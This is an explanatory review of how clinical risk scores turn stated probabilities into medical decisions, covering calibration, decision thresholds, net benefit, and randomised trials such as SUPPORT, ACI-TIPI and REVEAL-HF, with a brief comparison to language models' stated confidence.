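# What deployed clinical risk scores reveal about acting on machine-stated uncertainty

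## What a clinical risk score states and how it becomes a decision

A clinical risk score is a formula or model that uses a patient's data to calculate the probability of a specific event, or a number that represents that probability. The event might be a heart attack within ten years, death during a hospital stay, or sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. Diagnostic scores estimate how likely it is that the patient already has a disease. Some scores are simple enough for a doctor to add up at the bedside. Others run inside the hospital's electronic record and automatically display a percentage or an alarm. Researchers mostly call these tools clinical prediction models, and American officials now call many of them predictive AI.

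A clinical risk score is always a statement of uncertainty. A patient with a 20% risk of sepsis may or may not have it, and someone still has to decide whether to draw blood, start antibiotics or do neither. Clinicians have made such decisions with computer-generated estimates available since the 1970s, and many studies have examined the results.

### From the Leeds computer to the electronic record

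*Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems*, a survey, dates writing on computer diagnosis back to the mid-1950s and early clinical use to 1971, with a program called AAPhelp. F. T. de Dombal's group at Leeds University built it for acute abdominal pain, where a surgeon must distinguish appendicitis from pain that will pass. A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a form. The program compared them with the records of earlier patients using Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and printed a probability for each likely disease. In the group's first trial, the program's leading diagnosis was correct more often than that of the most senior clinician on the case. But the clinicians did not see the printout while they were deciding, so the trial did not show how it would affect their decisions.

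Other systems of the decade also ranked possible answers. MYCIN asked the physician simple questions, ran the answers through about 500 rules and listed, in order of probability, the bacteria that might be causing an infection. *Introducing AI to the molecular tumor board* describes it as one of the most important early uses of AI in medicine.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a later, large test of the Leeds program in eight British hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. It compared a baseline period with the period after the computers arrived. The first doctor to see the patient reached the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but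 there were so few deaths that the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

In four of the hospitals, the researchers had split the doctors into groups, and one group used only the structured paper form, with no computer. Accuracy rose from a baseline of 45.7% to 56.7% with the form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. So more than half of the improvement came without the computer's probabilities, probably because the form prompted junior doctors to ask the right questions. A before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that the hospitals were getting better anyway.

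Other researchers developed simple scores that can be calculated without a computer. The Wells rule, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues discuss in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), uses clinical signs and symptoms to estimate the probability of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, before any scan. Scores for heart disease include Framingham, SCORE and QRISK. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues report in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022) that there are over 300 models for cardiovascular risk, and that most prediction models never get past the development stage.

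The risk scores that do get into use are now often part of the electronic health record. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI built into the record, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. Both figures include models for billing and scheduling as well as models that predict illness. Most of these hospitals use models from the company that sells them the record system, according to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes*. One such model is the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for hospital inpatients. Most hospitals told ASTP that they evaluate their models for accuracy, but fewer evaluate all or most of them.

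### From patient data to outcome

Several steps lie between the data and any effect on the patient. The formula turns data into a probability, and the hospital displays it. A clinician notices it, believes it or not, and acts or does not. Any action then helps the patient, harms the patient or makes no difference. Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, describes a similar sequence for health software in general: a user interacts with the system, receives information, changes a decision, alters the care and so changes the outcome. Fewer events typically occur at each successive step, and a good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next. A risk score's path from data to probability, display, attention, belief, action and outcome has six steps. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others,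 all six would succeed about one time in four.

The eight-hospital study of the Leeds program is an early record of such losses. Doctors were meant to complete a form for each of 12,610 patients, but they completed 9,751. The organisers encouraged doctors to get the computer's answer on the spot for 7,757 patients. Doctors ran the computer themselves in 3,451 of those cases, and a research assistant ran it for them in another 2,298.

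Any of these steps can fail. A nurse may enter a blood pressure an hour late, so that the formula uses old data, or the formula may give the wrong probability from good data. The decision can also depend on whether the display is assistive, showing only the probability, or directive, recommending an action as well. Binuya and colleagues point out that an assistive display leaves more room for the clinician's judgement. It also gives less help to someone who does not know what to do about a 20% risk. Finally, the clinician may override an alert, which means dismissing it without doing what it advises.

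It is easy to overlook the step from predicting a risk to deciding what to do about it. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, imagine an intensive care unit with an alarm that goes off when a patient's chance of needing a breathing tube within 48 hours exceeds 50%. It goes off for a patient who looks well. The staff already take vital signs every hour, they wouldn't increase breathing support on a prediction alone, and more tests probably wouldn't change their minds. Even if the prediction were nearly perfect, they would have no way to act on it. The paper also imagines software that detects a misplaced breathing tube on a standard chest X-ray. Staff already do this within minutes, so each alert only makes them check what they already know.

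These are thought experiments, but Vinnakota and colleagues also note that few decision-support systems have improved patient outcomes in randomised trials. They attribute this partly to clinicians who agree on a treatment but carry it out in quite different ways.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

The probability has two properties that people often confuse, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who have the event above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of patients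 given a 20% risk have the event.

A score can rank patients well and still give them inaccurate probabilities, because ranking ignores the size of the numbers. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, take a model for high-grade prostate cancer and divide all its predictions by ten. Every man keeps his place in the order, so the AUROC does not change. But a man whose risk is 40% is now told it is 4%, so he turns down a biopsy that might have found an aggressive cancer.

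*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation in two million British patients. NICE Framingham, the British guideline body's version of the Framingham score, ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2. But Framingham overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional cut-off of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention and QRISK2 would select 110, so a health service that chose the score with the higher AUROC would select nearly twice as many men.

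Calibration comes in degrees. In the loosest sense, a model is calibrated if its average prediction matches the overall event rate, even if its predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for the rest. A stricter sense requires that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event, and this is what matters to somebody reading a single score. A still stricter sense requires the right probability for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. Even a well-calibrated 20% therefore describes the group of patients who get that number, and some of them will be at much higher risk than others because of factors the model leaves out.

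A score can be miscalibrated for ordinary reasons. A model developed at a university hospital, where a disease is common, will tend to overestimate risk at a district hospital where the disease is rarer. A model too complex for the data behind it fits noise, so its predictions for new patients are too extreme. Researchers could catch much of this by checking calibration, but systematic reviews have found that they assess it far less often than discrimination.

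### Where the decision threshold comes from

A probability leads to a decision only once somebody has chosen a threshold, the score above which an alert fires or the advice is to act. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes the standard way to work out the threshold for a treatment.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the condition. Treating someone who has it brings a benefit B, compared with leaving that person untreated. Treating someone who does not have it does a harm H, again compared with leaving that person alone. On average, treating gains pB and costs (1 − p)H, so it is worth doing when

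pB > (1 − p)H

Collecting the terms in p gives p(H + B) > H, or

p > H / (H + B)

Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters. If H is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

Suppose a score gives 20% to a patient whose true risk is 8%. Based on the score, the expected value of treatment is 0.20 × 9 − 0.80 × 1, a gain of 1. Based on the true risk, it is 0.08 × 9 − 0.92 × 1, a loss of 0.2. The error reverses the decision because the two figures fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold, and the patient gets a treatment that is not worthwhile by the clinician's own values. A larger error, such as a score of 60% when the true risk is 30%, would not change the decision, because both figures are well above 10%.

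People with different values will reasonably set different thresholds. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The common advice is to do more extensive surgery when that probability is 10% or higher, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers). A woman with an estimated probability of 15% would therefore have extensive surgery if her surgeon used the 5% threshold and conservative surgery if her surgeon used the 40% threshold.

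The threshold depends on the treatment too. Vickers and colleagues imagine a preventive drug that cuts the risk of a cardiac event by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. A patient's risk must be at least 10% for the benefit to match or exceed the harm. If the drug cuts the risk by a fifth, 5% is enough. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive the same rule for treatments meant to prevent an event. The threshold is the risk of harm from the treatment divided by the relative reduction in risk, multiplied by how heavily the patient weighs the harm against the event. A patient who minds the side effect twice as much as the cardiac event would need a risk of 20% before taking the weaker drug. When a further test is available, Pauker and Kassirer's approach gives two thresholds. Patients below the lower one get no treatment, those between the two get the test, and those above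 the upper one get immediate treatment.

Doctors do not follow this arithmetic very closely. Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that the original model has seen little use in practice because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors apply. One possible reason for the gap is that people do not maximise expected utility. This seems a fair objection to the model as a description of how doctors decide, but a much weaker one to the model as a standard for how a probability should affect a decision, provided someone can put at least rough values on H and B.

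### Net benefit, and how a score can be worse than none

Neither a high AUROC nor good calibration shows that using a score does any good. Net benefit is a measure that tries to. It counts the true positives (people with the condition whom the score flags), subtracts the false positives at a discount, and divides by the number of patients:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / patients

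The discount w is the odds at the threshold, H/B, which is 1/9 at a threshold of 10%. Vickers and colleagues compare the result to net profit, with true positives as income, false positives as spending and w as the exchange rate. In their example, 10% of men have high-grade prostate cancer, and a test catches 40% of the cancers and clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, the test finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 needless biopsies. Since 40 − 90/9 is 30, the net benefit is 30/1,000, or 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. This has to be higher than the net benefit of doing a biopsy on nobody or on everybody, neither of which needs the test. Doing a biopsy on nobody always scores 0, and doing one on everybody also scores 0 at this threshold, because 100 − 900/9 is 0.

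A score is worse than no score when its net benefit is lower than that of both those blanket policies. In an extreme case, every patient on a ward has an 8% risk and the score gives all of them 20%. A clinician who has no score but knows the ward's usual rate, and who treats above a threshold of 10%, treats nobody. With the score, the same clinician treats everybody, which produces 8 true positives and 92 false positives per 100 patients, a net benefit of about −0.02.

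Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated less extreme cases, with 500,000 artificial patients for each combination of discrimination and event rate. Miscalibration always lowered net benefit, though less so when discrimination was better. It sometimes made the score worse than a blanket policy, either when the score overestimated risk and the threshold was above the event rate, as on the ward just described, or when it underestimated risk and the threshold was below the event rate. In the second situation, treating everyone is the sensible default, and the low estimates wrongly leave some patients untreated. Predictions that were too close to the average lowered net benefit but never made a score worse than a blanket policy.

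They found the same pattern in real patients. A model developed on 150 Norwegian men predicted whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer held only benign tissue, in which case surgery would not help. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 on 315 men in Indiana, a value many would still call respectable. Yet it did worse than a blanket policy at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibration, which means adjusting a model's stated probabilities to match the frequencies observed in the new patients, removed the harm. However, they recalibrated and tested the model on the same Indiana patients, which is about the easiest test possible.

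### The arithmetic of rare events

Many of the events that hospitals most want to predict are uncommon, and this alone produces many false alarms. An alarm's sensitivity is the share of people with the condition for whom it fires, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom it does not. If 40 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, an alarm with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% fires for 24 of the 40 and misses the other 16. It also fires for 10% of the 960 patients without sepsis, which is 96 people. Staff therefore get 120 alerts, of which 24 are correct. The share of alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is 20%. The alert burden, which is the number of alerts that staff must deal with, is five for each case detected.

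The PPV depends on both the alarm and how common sepsis is in the ward. In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the same alarm gives 120 true alerts and 80 false ones, a PPV of 60%. The AUROC does not depend on how common the event is. In the 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for some researchers' claim that this makes it misleading for rare events. They argue that the AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and that no AUROC threshold makes a model useful.

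An alarm can carry useful information even if only one in five alerts is a true case. On the first ward, a patient has a 4% chance of sepsis before an alert and a 20% chance after one. Among the 880 patients with no alert, the chance is under 2%. Whether 20% is enough to act on depends on the action. At a threshold of 10%, acting on every alert yields 24 − 96/9, or about 13 net true positives per 1,000 patients. At a threshold of 20% it yields zero, and at 25% it yields −8. Acting on every alert is worthwhile only when the PPV exceeds the threshold for the action, so the same alarm might justify a quick look at the patient but not a treatment with serious side effects. This calculation leaves out the time and effort of answering 120 alerts.

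### Alert fatigue, automation bias and calibration drift

Alert fatigue means that people who receive many alerts, most of them false or unhelpful, respond to them less and less. Vinnakota and colleagues report that staff often override or ignore 70% to 80% of alerts, and they link these rates to alerts that give people nothing useful to do.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without checking it enough, so that the user repeats its errors. Adams and colleagues worried in 1986 that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer, though they thought this had not happened in their hospitals.

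Calibration drift is the loss of calibration over time as patients, treatment or records change. If 20% of patients given a 20% risk had the predicted outcome when a score was released, that share may be different some years later, even if the formula hasn't changed.

### The same question for language models

Users of language models, the AI systems that answer questions in ordinary text, are in much the same position. An answer may include "probably" or "90% sure". Such wording is the model's stated confidence, an indication in words or numbers of how likely its answer is to be right. Some hospitals already use such systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported that, of 2,174 American hospitals in a 2024 survey, 31.5% had generative AI built into the electronic record and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year.

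The event is now the correctness of the answer, but the same definitions and threshold apply. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 90%, about 90% are right, and researchers summarise departures from this as calibration error. If acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 9, users should not act on an answer that is less than 90% likely to be right. If a model states 95% on questions where it is right 80% of the time, users who follow this rule will act on its answers and lose an average of 1 each time.

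A system can also abstain, declining to give a prediction or an answer when its uncertainty is too high. Abstention builds a threshold into the system, and whoever sets it has to guess at the harms and benefits its users face. A language model's numbers are also harder to check than a sepsis score's. A sepsis score predicts one event, so a hospital can count how often that event followed, but a language model takes questions of every kind, and for many of them nobody checks later whether the answer was right.

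## Controlled trials that showed clinicians a probability

The most direct way to test whether a probability changes care is to show it to some clinicians, withhold it from others and compare what happens to their patients. Few prediction models have gone through such a trial. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) attribute this to cost and to there being too many models to test them all. They prefer to randomise doctors or hospitals rather than patients, because a doctor who sees the score for half of her patients may get better at judging the other half too, which would make the trial understate the score's effect.

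### SUPPORT: survival estimates and a nurse

SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, enrolled adults with at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses at five American teaching hospitals, and 47% died within six months. The researchers wanted fewer patients to die slowly, in pain and on machines.

*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported on both phases of the project. The first phase, two years of observation, found substantial shortcomings in care. Only 47% of physicians knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

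The second phase was the trial, with 4,804 patients, in which the researchers randomised physicians by specialty group. Physicians in the intervention group received estimates of the patient's chance of surviving to each day up to six months, the likely results of CPR and the likely disability at two months. They also had a specially trained nurse, who met repeatedly with the patient, the family and the staff to find out what the patient wanted and to explain what was likely to happen.

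The intervention changed almost nothing. In the control group, 37% of patients discussed their CPR preferences with a physician, compared with 40% in the intervention group. For the other outcomes, Connors and colleagues give adjusted ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups. The ratio was 1.02 for do-not-resuscitate orders and 0.97 for days spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death. Physicians' knowledge of their patients' wishes came closest to an improvement, at 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.49. Reported pain was, if anything, slightly worse. The trial was large enough to find a useful effect. The interval for hospital resources ran from 0.99 to 1.12, which allows for a saving of about 1% at most.

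SUPPORT provided the estimates together with a nurse, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the estimates. But the two together achieved so little that the estimates alone seem unlikely to have achieved much.

The result surprised people, who proposed many explanations. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) sorted these into eleven kinds in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*. Some critics blamed the conduct of the trial. They argued that patient selection was biased against finding an effect, that the hospitals did not carry out the intervention as designed, that it needed more years on site or an earlier start with each patient, or that the researchers measured the wrong outcomes. Others blamed the intervention itself. They argued that doctors could too easily ignore the nurses, that the approach was too polite, that it presented the information badly, that it bypassed primary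 care physicians, or that it treated resuscitation as a yes-or-no matter. The last two explanations were that usual care had no serious flaw to correct, and that the researchers were wrong to try to improve these patients' last months through individual decisions at all.

Lynn and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SUPPORT, examined the first ten explanations and judged each inadequate. They left the eleventh to a companion paper and urged readers to rethink the assumptions behind the trial. Their case against any single explanation is persuasive, but several small problems together could still have produced the result.

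### ACI-TIPI: a probability on the electrocardiogram

A patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain may have acute cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The term covers heart attacks and unstable angina, which can lead to a heart attack. A doctor must decide whether to send the patient to the coronary care unit, a telemetry unit (where staff monitor the heart remotely), an ordinary ward or home. ACI-TIPI, the Acute Cardiac Ischemia Time-Insensitive Predictive Instrument, is a risk score built into the electrocardiograph. It combines the patient's age, sex and type of pain with the machine's reading of the heart tracing, and prints the probability of ischaemia at the top of the printout.

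*Use of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)* (1998) reports a controlled trial with 10,689 patients in ten American emergency departments. Electrocardiographs printed the probability of acute cardiac ischemia for some patients and left it off for others. The table gives the main changes.

| Patients | Coronary care unit, without and with the score | Telemetry unit, without and with the score | Home, without and with the score |
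|---|---|---|---|
| No ischaemia, hospitals with many coronary care beds and few telemetry beds | 15%, 12% | not given | 49%, 52% |
| Seen by unsupervised residents, all hospitals | 14%, 10% | 39%, 31% | 45%, 56% |
| Stable angina, hospitals with many coronary care beds | 26%, 13% | not given | 20%, 22% |
| Stable angina, hospitals with many telemetry beds | not given | 68%, 59% | 10%, 21% |

Stable angina is chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion, and patients who have it can often go home. The score therefore reduced the use of monitored beds by people who probably did not need them. Doctors sent 96% of patients with a heart attack or unstable angina to a coronary care or telemetry unit, whether or not the probability was shown. This is reassuring, because a score that leads doctors to send more people home could easily lead them to send home patients who need to stay.

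The effect depended on the beds available. Showing the probability reduced admissions to coronary care where coronary care beds were plentiful, and to telemetry where telemetry beds were plentiful. Doctors with spare beds presumably use them for doubtful cases, where a low printed probability can change the decision. The effect was also large among unsupervised residents (doctors still in specialist training), who sent home 25% more patients in relative terms (interval 8% to 45%).

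All of these results come from subgroups. The first row of the table, which covers the patients the score was most meant to help, has a p-value of 0.09, so that result could plausibly be due to chance. The paper's projection that wide use might prevent more than 200,000 unnecessary hospitalisations in the United States is therefore optimistic. Still, the researchers had expected the effect to vary with bed capacity and supervision, which makes the pattern more believable than one found by searching the data afterwards.

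Two smaller trials fit this picture fairly well. In *Impact of the acute cardiac ischemia time-insensitive predictive instrument (ACI-TIPI)*, Sarasin, Reymond and colleagues (1994) tested the score on 418 patients at a teaching hospital in Geneva, turning the printout on in alternate months. Triage there was already very accurate but slow. When doctors in their first emergency rotation saw patients with ischaemia, the score shortened the time to a decision and departure by 0.7 hours, or 19%. Neither the appropriateness of the decisions nor mortality changed. The analysis left out 111 patients who stayed overnight, which is a limitation in a study of length of stay.

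Westfall, Van Vorst and colleagues (2006), in *Triage and Diagnosis of Chest Pain in Rural Hospitals*, repeated the experiment with 1,861 patients in ten small hospitals and a clinic in north-east Colorado. The nearest major hospital was 50 to 180 miles away, so the hard decision was often whether to transfer the patient. The score made no significant difference. Doctors sent home 5.2% of patients with acute ischaemia without the score and 3.0% with it (p = 0.4), and diagnostic accuracy was 86.8% without it and 89.0% with it (p = 0.15). Westfall and colleagues write that the small changes were consistently in the direction of better care. However, doctors using the score sent home slightly fewer of the patients without ischaemia (51.2%, compared with 53.2% without the score), and the researchers had hoped to see fewer transfers in this group.

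These doctors had less room for improvement, since they already admitted or transferred about 95% of patients with acute ischaemia. The newest version of the software printed the score on a second sheet, and the researchers found several cases in which the physician had not seen that sheet. Staff could also bypass the score, and nobody recorded when a doctor had used it.

### Utrecht: the same model with and without advice

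About 30% of patients feel sick or vomit in the first day after a general anaesthetic, and anaesthetists can reduce the risk with preventive drugs. Researchers at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands tested an existing model of this risk on their own patients. Its high predictions were too high, its low ones were too low, and its AUROC was only 0.62. They refitted it to local data, which corrected the calibration and raised the AUROC to 0.68, still only moderate.

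They then randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated more than 12,000 patients in under two years. For one group, an assistive display showed the patient's predicted risk throughout the operation, without advice about what to do. The other group worked as usual.

With the display, anaesthetists gave more preventive treatment to high-risk patients and less to low-risk ones. Among the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risks, 12% received no preventive treatment, compared with 23% under usual care. But overall, 41% of patients had nausea or vomiting with the display and 43% without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

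The overall difference in treatment was small, which helps explain this result. Anaesthetists with the display gave an average of about 0.75 preventive treatments per patient, and the others gave about 0.66. If each treatment prevents a quarter of cases, as the researchers had assumed, the extra 0.09 would spare about one patient in a hundred, but they had designed the trial to detect a fall of ten in a hundred. In the highest-risk tenth of patients, the difference was about half a treatment per patient, which should have spared around eight in a hundred, yet the rates in the two groups were 68% and 69%. Kappen and colleagues could not establish whether the model was too inaccurate, the change in prescribing was too small or the drugs were less effective than earlier trials had suggested. They also found that anaesthetists without the display were already giving more treatment to patients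 at higher risk, so the trial was testing the model against reasonable clinical judgement.

In *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*, Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2015) examined how the anaesthetists had used the numbers. They interviewed eight of them and surveyed the 57 included in the trial's analysis, of whom 53 replied. Most did not see nausea as a major problem and made decisions about it largely by feel. "In my mind, I am not actually calculating the risk," one resident said. Those who had seen the predictions said they used them but could not explain how. One had relied on the numbers for a while and then stopped, without knowing why.

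An anaesthetist who reads "60%" still has to remember how much each drug lowers the risk, consider whether the patient has diabetes or another condition that makes a drug unsuitable, and decide how many drugs to give, while other things in the operating theatre are more urgent. The authors think that a probability without a recommendation makes doctors reason slowly and deliberately about a decision they normally make quickly. Anaesthetists who had used the display were also more in favour of a recommendation than those who had not, several of whom thought the risk alone would be enough, mainly as a reminder.

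There were only eight interviews, they took place at the end of the trial, and people are not always good at explaining their own habits. The interviews also do not show whether using the number was too much work or whether the anaesthetists did not know how to combine it with their experience. In the survey, anaesthetists with a more favourable attitude to preventing nausea had not given more preventive drugs than the others, so persuading doctors that the outcome matters would probably not have been enough.

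The researchers next tried a directive display, which showed a recommended treatment along with the risk. The recommendations largely followed international guidelines. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) reports that prescribing changed more than in the first study and that fewer patients had nausea and vomiting. According to Kappen and colleagues, no one had previously compared an assistive and a directive display of the same model in a single hospital.

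The comparison is weaker than it looks because the second study had no randomised control group. It compared patients before and after the recommendations appeared, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed. One known change is that 34 of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study had taken part in the first and had received its results. They knew that their department had a nausea problem and that modest increases in treatment had not solved it. Kappen and colleagues answer that prescribing and outcomes both changed most where the predicted risk was highest, as one would expect if the display were responsible. This pattern supports their explanation, but anaesthetists who had learned from the first trial would also have concentrated the extra drugs on high-risk patients.

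### REVEAL-HF and the cancer conversations

By the next large trial, hospitals could automatically show a risk estimate to anyone who opened a patient's record. *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) reports REVEAL-HF, a trial that randomised 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven Health System. For half of them, an alert showed clinicians the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, says the alert appeared while the clinician was entering orders and included a coloured bar running from very low to very high risk.

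The primary outcome was readmission within 30 days or death within a year. It occurred in 38.9% of patients in the alert group and 39.3% in the usual-care group. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the patient counts, runs from about four percentage points lower with alerts to three points higher, so a large benefit is unlikely. The decisions that might have led to a benefit did not change either. Clinicians prescribed the same heart failure drugs, implanted defibrillators at similar rates and made similar numbers of referrals to palliative care.

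One reason may be that the model put few patients at high risk. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) reports that about a quarter of patients had an estimated risk below 5%, nearly half were between 5% and 15%, and a fifth were between 15% and 30%. That leaves about 6%, or some 200 people in the trial, with a risk above 30%. For most patients, then, the alert told doctors that the patient would probably survive the year, which gave them little reason to do anything differently. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the information might have helped a group of patients too small for their trial to detect the benefit. The results for the sickest patients don't support that possibility, though. In the high-risk group, clinicians referred 15.6% of patients to palliative care with the alert and 23.4% without it, and chance could explain that difference.

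Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, also acknowledged that many clinicians may pay little attention to alerts in the record. Clinicians received a median of five alerts each during the trial, and patients generated a median of nine each, so the same patient's risk could appear repeatedly.

A University of Pennsylvania trial that also used predictions of death had a very different result. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to get cancer specialists to hold more serious illness conversations, in which a clinician asks patients what they understand about their illness and what matters most to them. The trial had 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine clinics. All the clinics began with usual care, and every four weeks a randomly chosen pair of clinic groups switched to the mortality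 estimates and nudges.

Under this system, each clinician received a weekly email showing how many conversations they had held and how that compared with their colleagues' totals. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk of dying within 180 days, excluding anyone below 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having the conversation, unless the clinician had opted out or the patient had recently had a conversation.

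Conversations with high-risk patients rose from 3.6% of encounters to 15.2%. After adjustment for clinic and time, the increase was 11.6 percentage points. A longer follow-up, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found that most of the effect lasted to 40 weeks, with rates of 3.4% and 13.5%. More than four in five encounters with high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation.

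Manz and colleagues cannot say which component caused the increase in conversations, but their data contain two clues. Before the trial, clinicians had already been trained in these conversations and had received weekly emails comparing them with their peers for about a year. Conversations were still rare, so training and peer comparison had not been sufficient. But the new system also raised the rate of conversations with patients the model had not flagged, from 0.9% of encounters to 3.0%. This relative increase was nearly as large as the one among flagged patients, even though the text messages did not cover unflagged patients. Some of the effect must therefore have come from something other than knowing who was at high risk, perhaps a general habit of thinking about prognosis.

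The clinicians also probably did not have to interpret a probability. According to Manz and colleagues, the list produced from the model's output showed the patients' identities, details of any earlier conversations and a box for opting out, under a heading saying that these patients might benefit from a conversation.

### Why some trials changed care and others did not

The trials' results differ partly because REVEAL-HF's main outcome was death or readmission, while the Pennsylvania trial's was a recorded conversation, which is much easier to change. Manz and colleagues also looked at end-of-life outcomes and found no difference in hospital deaths, intensive care use or hospice enrolment. The exception was cancer drug treatment in the last 14 days of life, which fell from 10.4% of patients who died to 7.5%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because statistical adjustment turned a modest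 difference into a very large one (an odds ratio of 0.25) and the control group had only 24 such cases. The choice of outcome doesn't fully explain the contrast between the trials, because REVEAL-HF found no change in clinicians' decisions either.

Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, studied 76 people in Berlin with poorly functioning kidney transplants. For half of them, doctors could open a tab in the record and see the estimated risk that the transplant would fail within a year, marked as low, medium or high. The score was meant to prompt doctors to talk to high-risk patients about dialysis, another transplant or palliative care. Over the following year, 39% of patients in the group with the score recalled such a conversation, compared with 40% in the other group.

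The trial recruited only 76 of a planned 122 patients, so it could have missed even a substantial effect. Conversations were also far more common in the control group than the 10% to 15% the researchers had expected. But the lack of effect is plausible given how the doctors said they used the score. In the researchers' survey, one doctor reported using it at every relevant visit, and all the others at 30% of visits or fewer.

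A risk score seems to help only when doctors can act on it. The ACI-TIPI score arrived when a doctor had to decide within hours where to send the patient, and a low number supported a specific choice. In REVEAL-HF, it was much less clear what a doctor should do about a 12% risk of death within a year. More than four in five patients were already taking beta-blockers, one of the standard heart failure drugs. Some of the Berlin doctors likewise said that the score had no immediate consequence for care. But having an available action clearly isn't enough. The Utrecht anaesthetists had effective drugs at hand, and SUPPORT's physicians could have talked to their patients or written an order at any time.

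In SUPPORT, the model's survival estimates gave physicians little new information. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995), in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, compared the model's estimates with those of the patients' own physicians and found that the two ranked patients equally well. The model's AUROC was 0.78, and combining its estimates with the physicians' raised the figure to 0.82. A doctor reading the model's estimate would usually have seen something close to what he or she already thought. Oncologists may have had more to learn, since Manz and colleagues cite evidence that oncologists recognise in advance fewer than half of the patients who will die in the next 6 to 12 months.

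A better model does not solve this problem by itself. The Berlin model reached an AUROC of 0.92 in the trial, though only ten patients lost their transplants, and it had no detectable effect. Its most influential inputs included standard blood measures of kidney function and the time since the transplant, which transplant doctors already check. When a model ranks patients well using facts that doctors already know, they may learn nothing new from its predictions.

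The clearest ACI-TIPI effects were among unsupervised residents and, in Geneva, among doctors new to the emergency department. This fits the previous explanation, since less experienced people have more to learn from a formula. A resident working alone might also give the printout more weight because there is nobody else to ask. But inexperience can't be necessary, because the Pennsylvania clinicians were practising cancer specialists and changed their behaviour a good deal.

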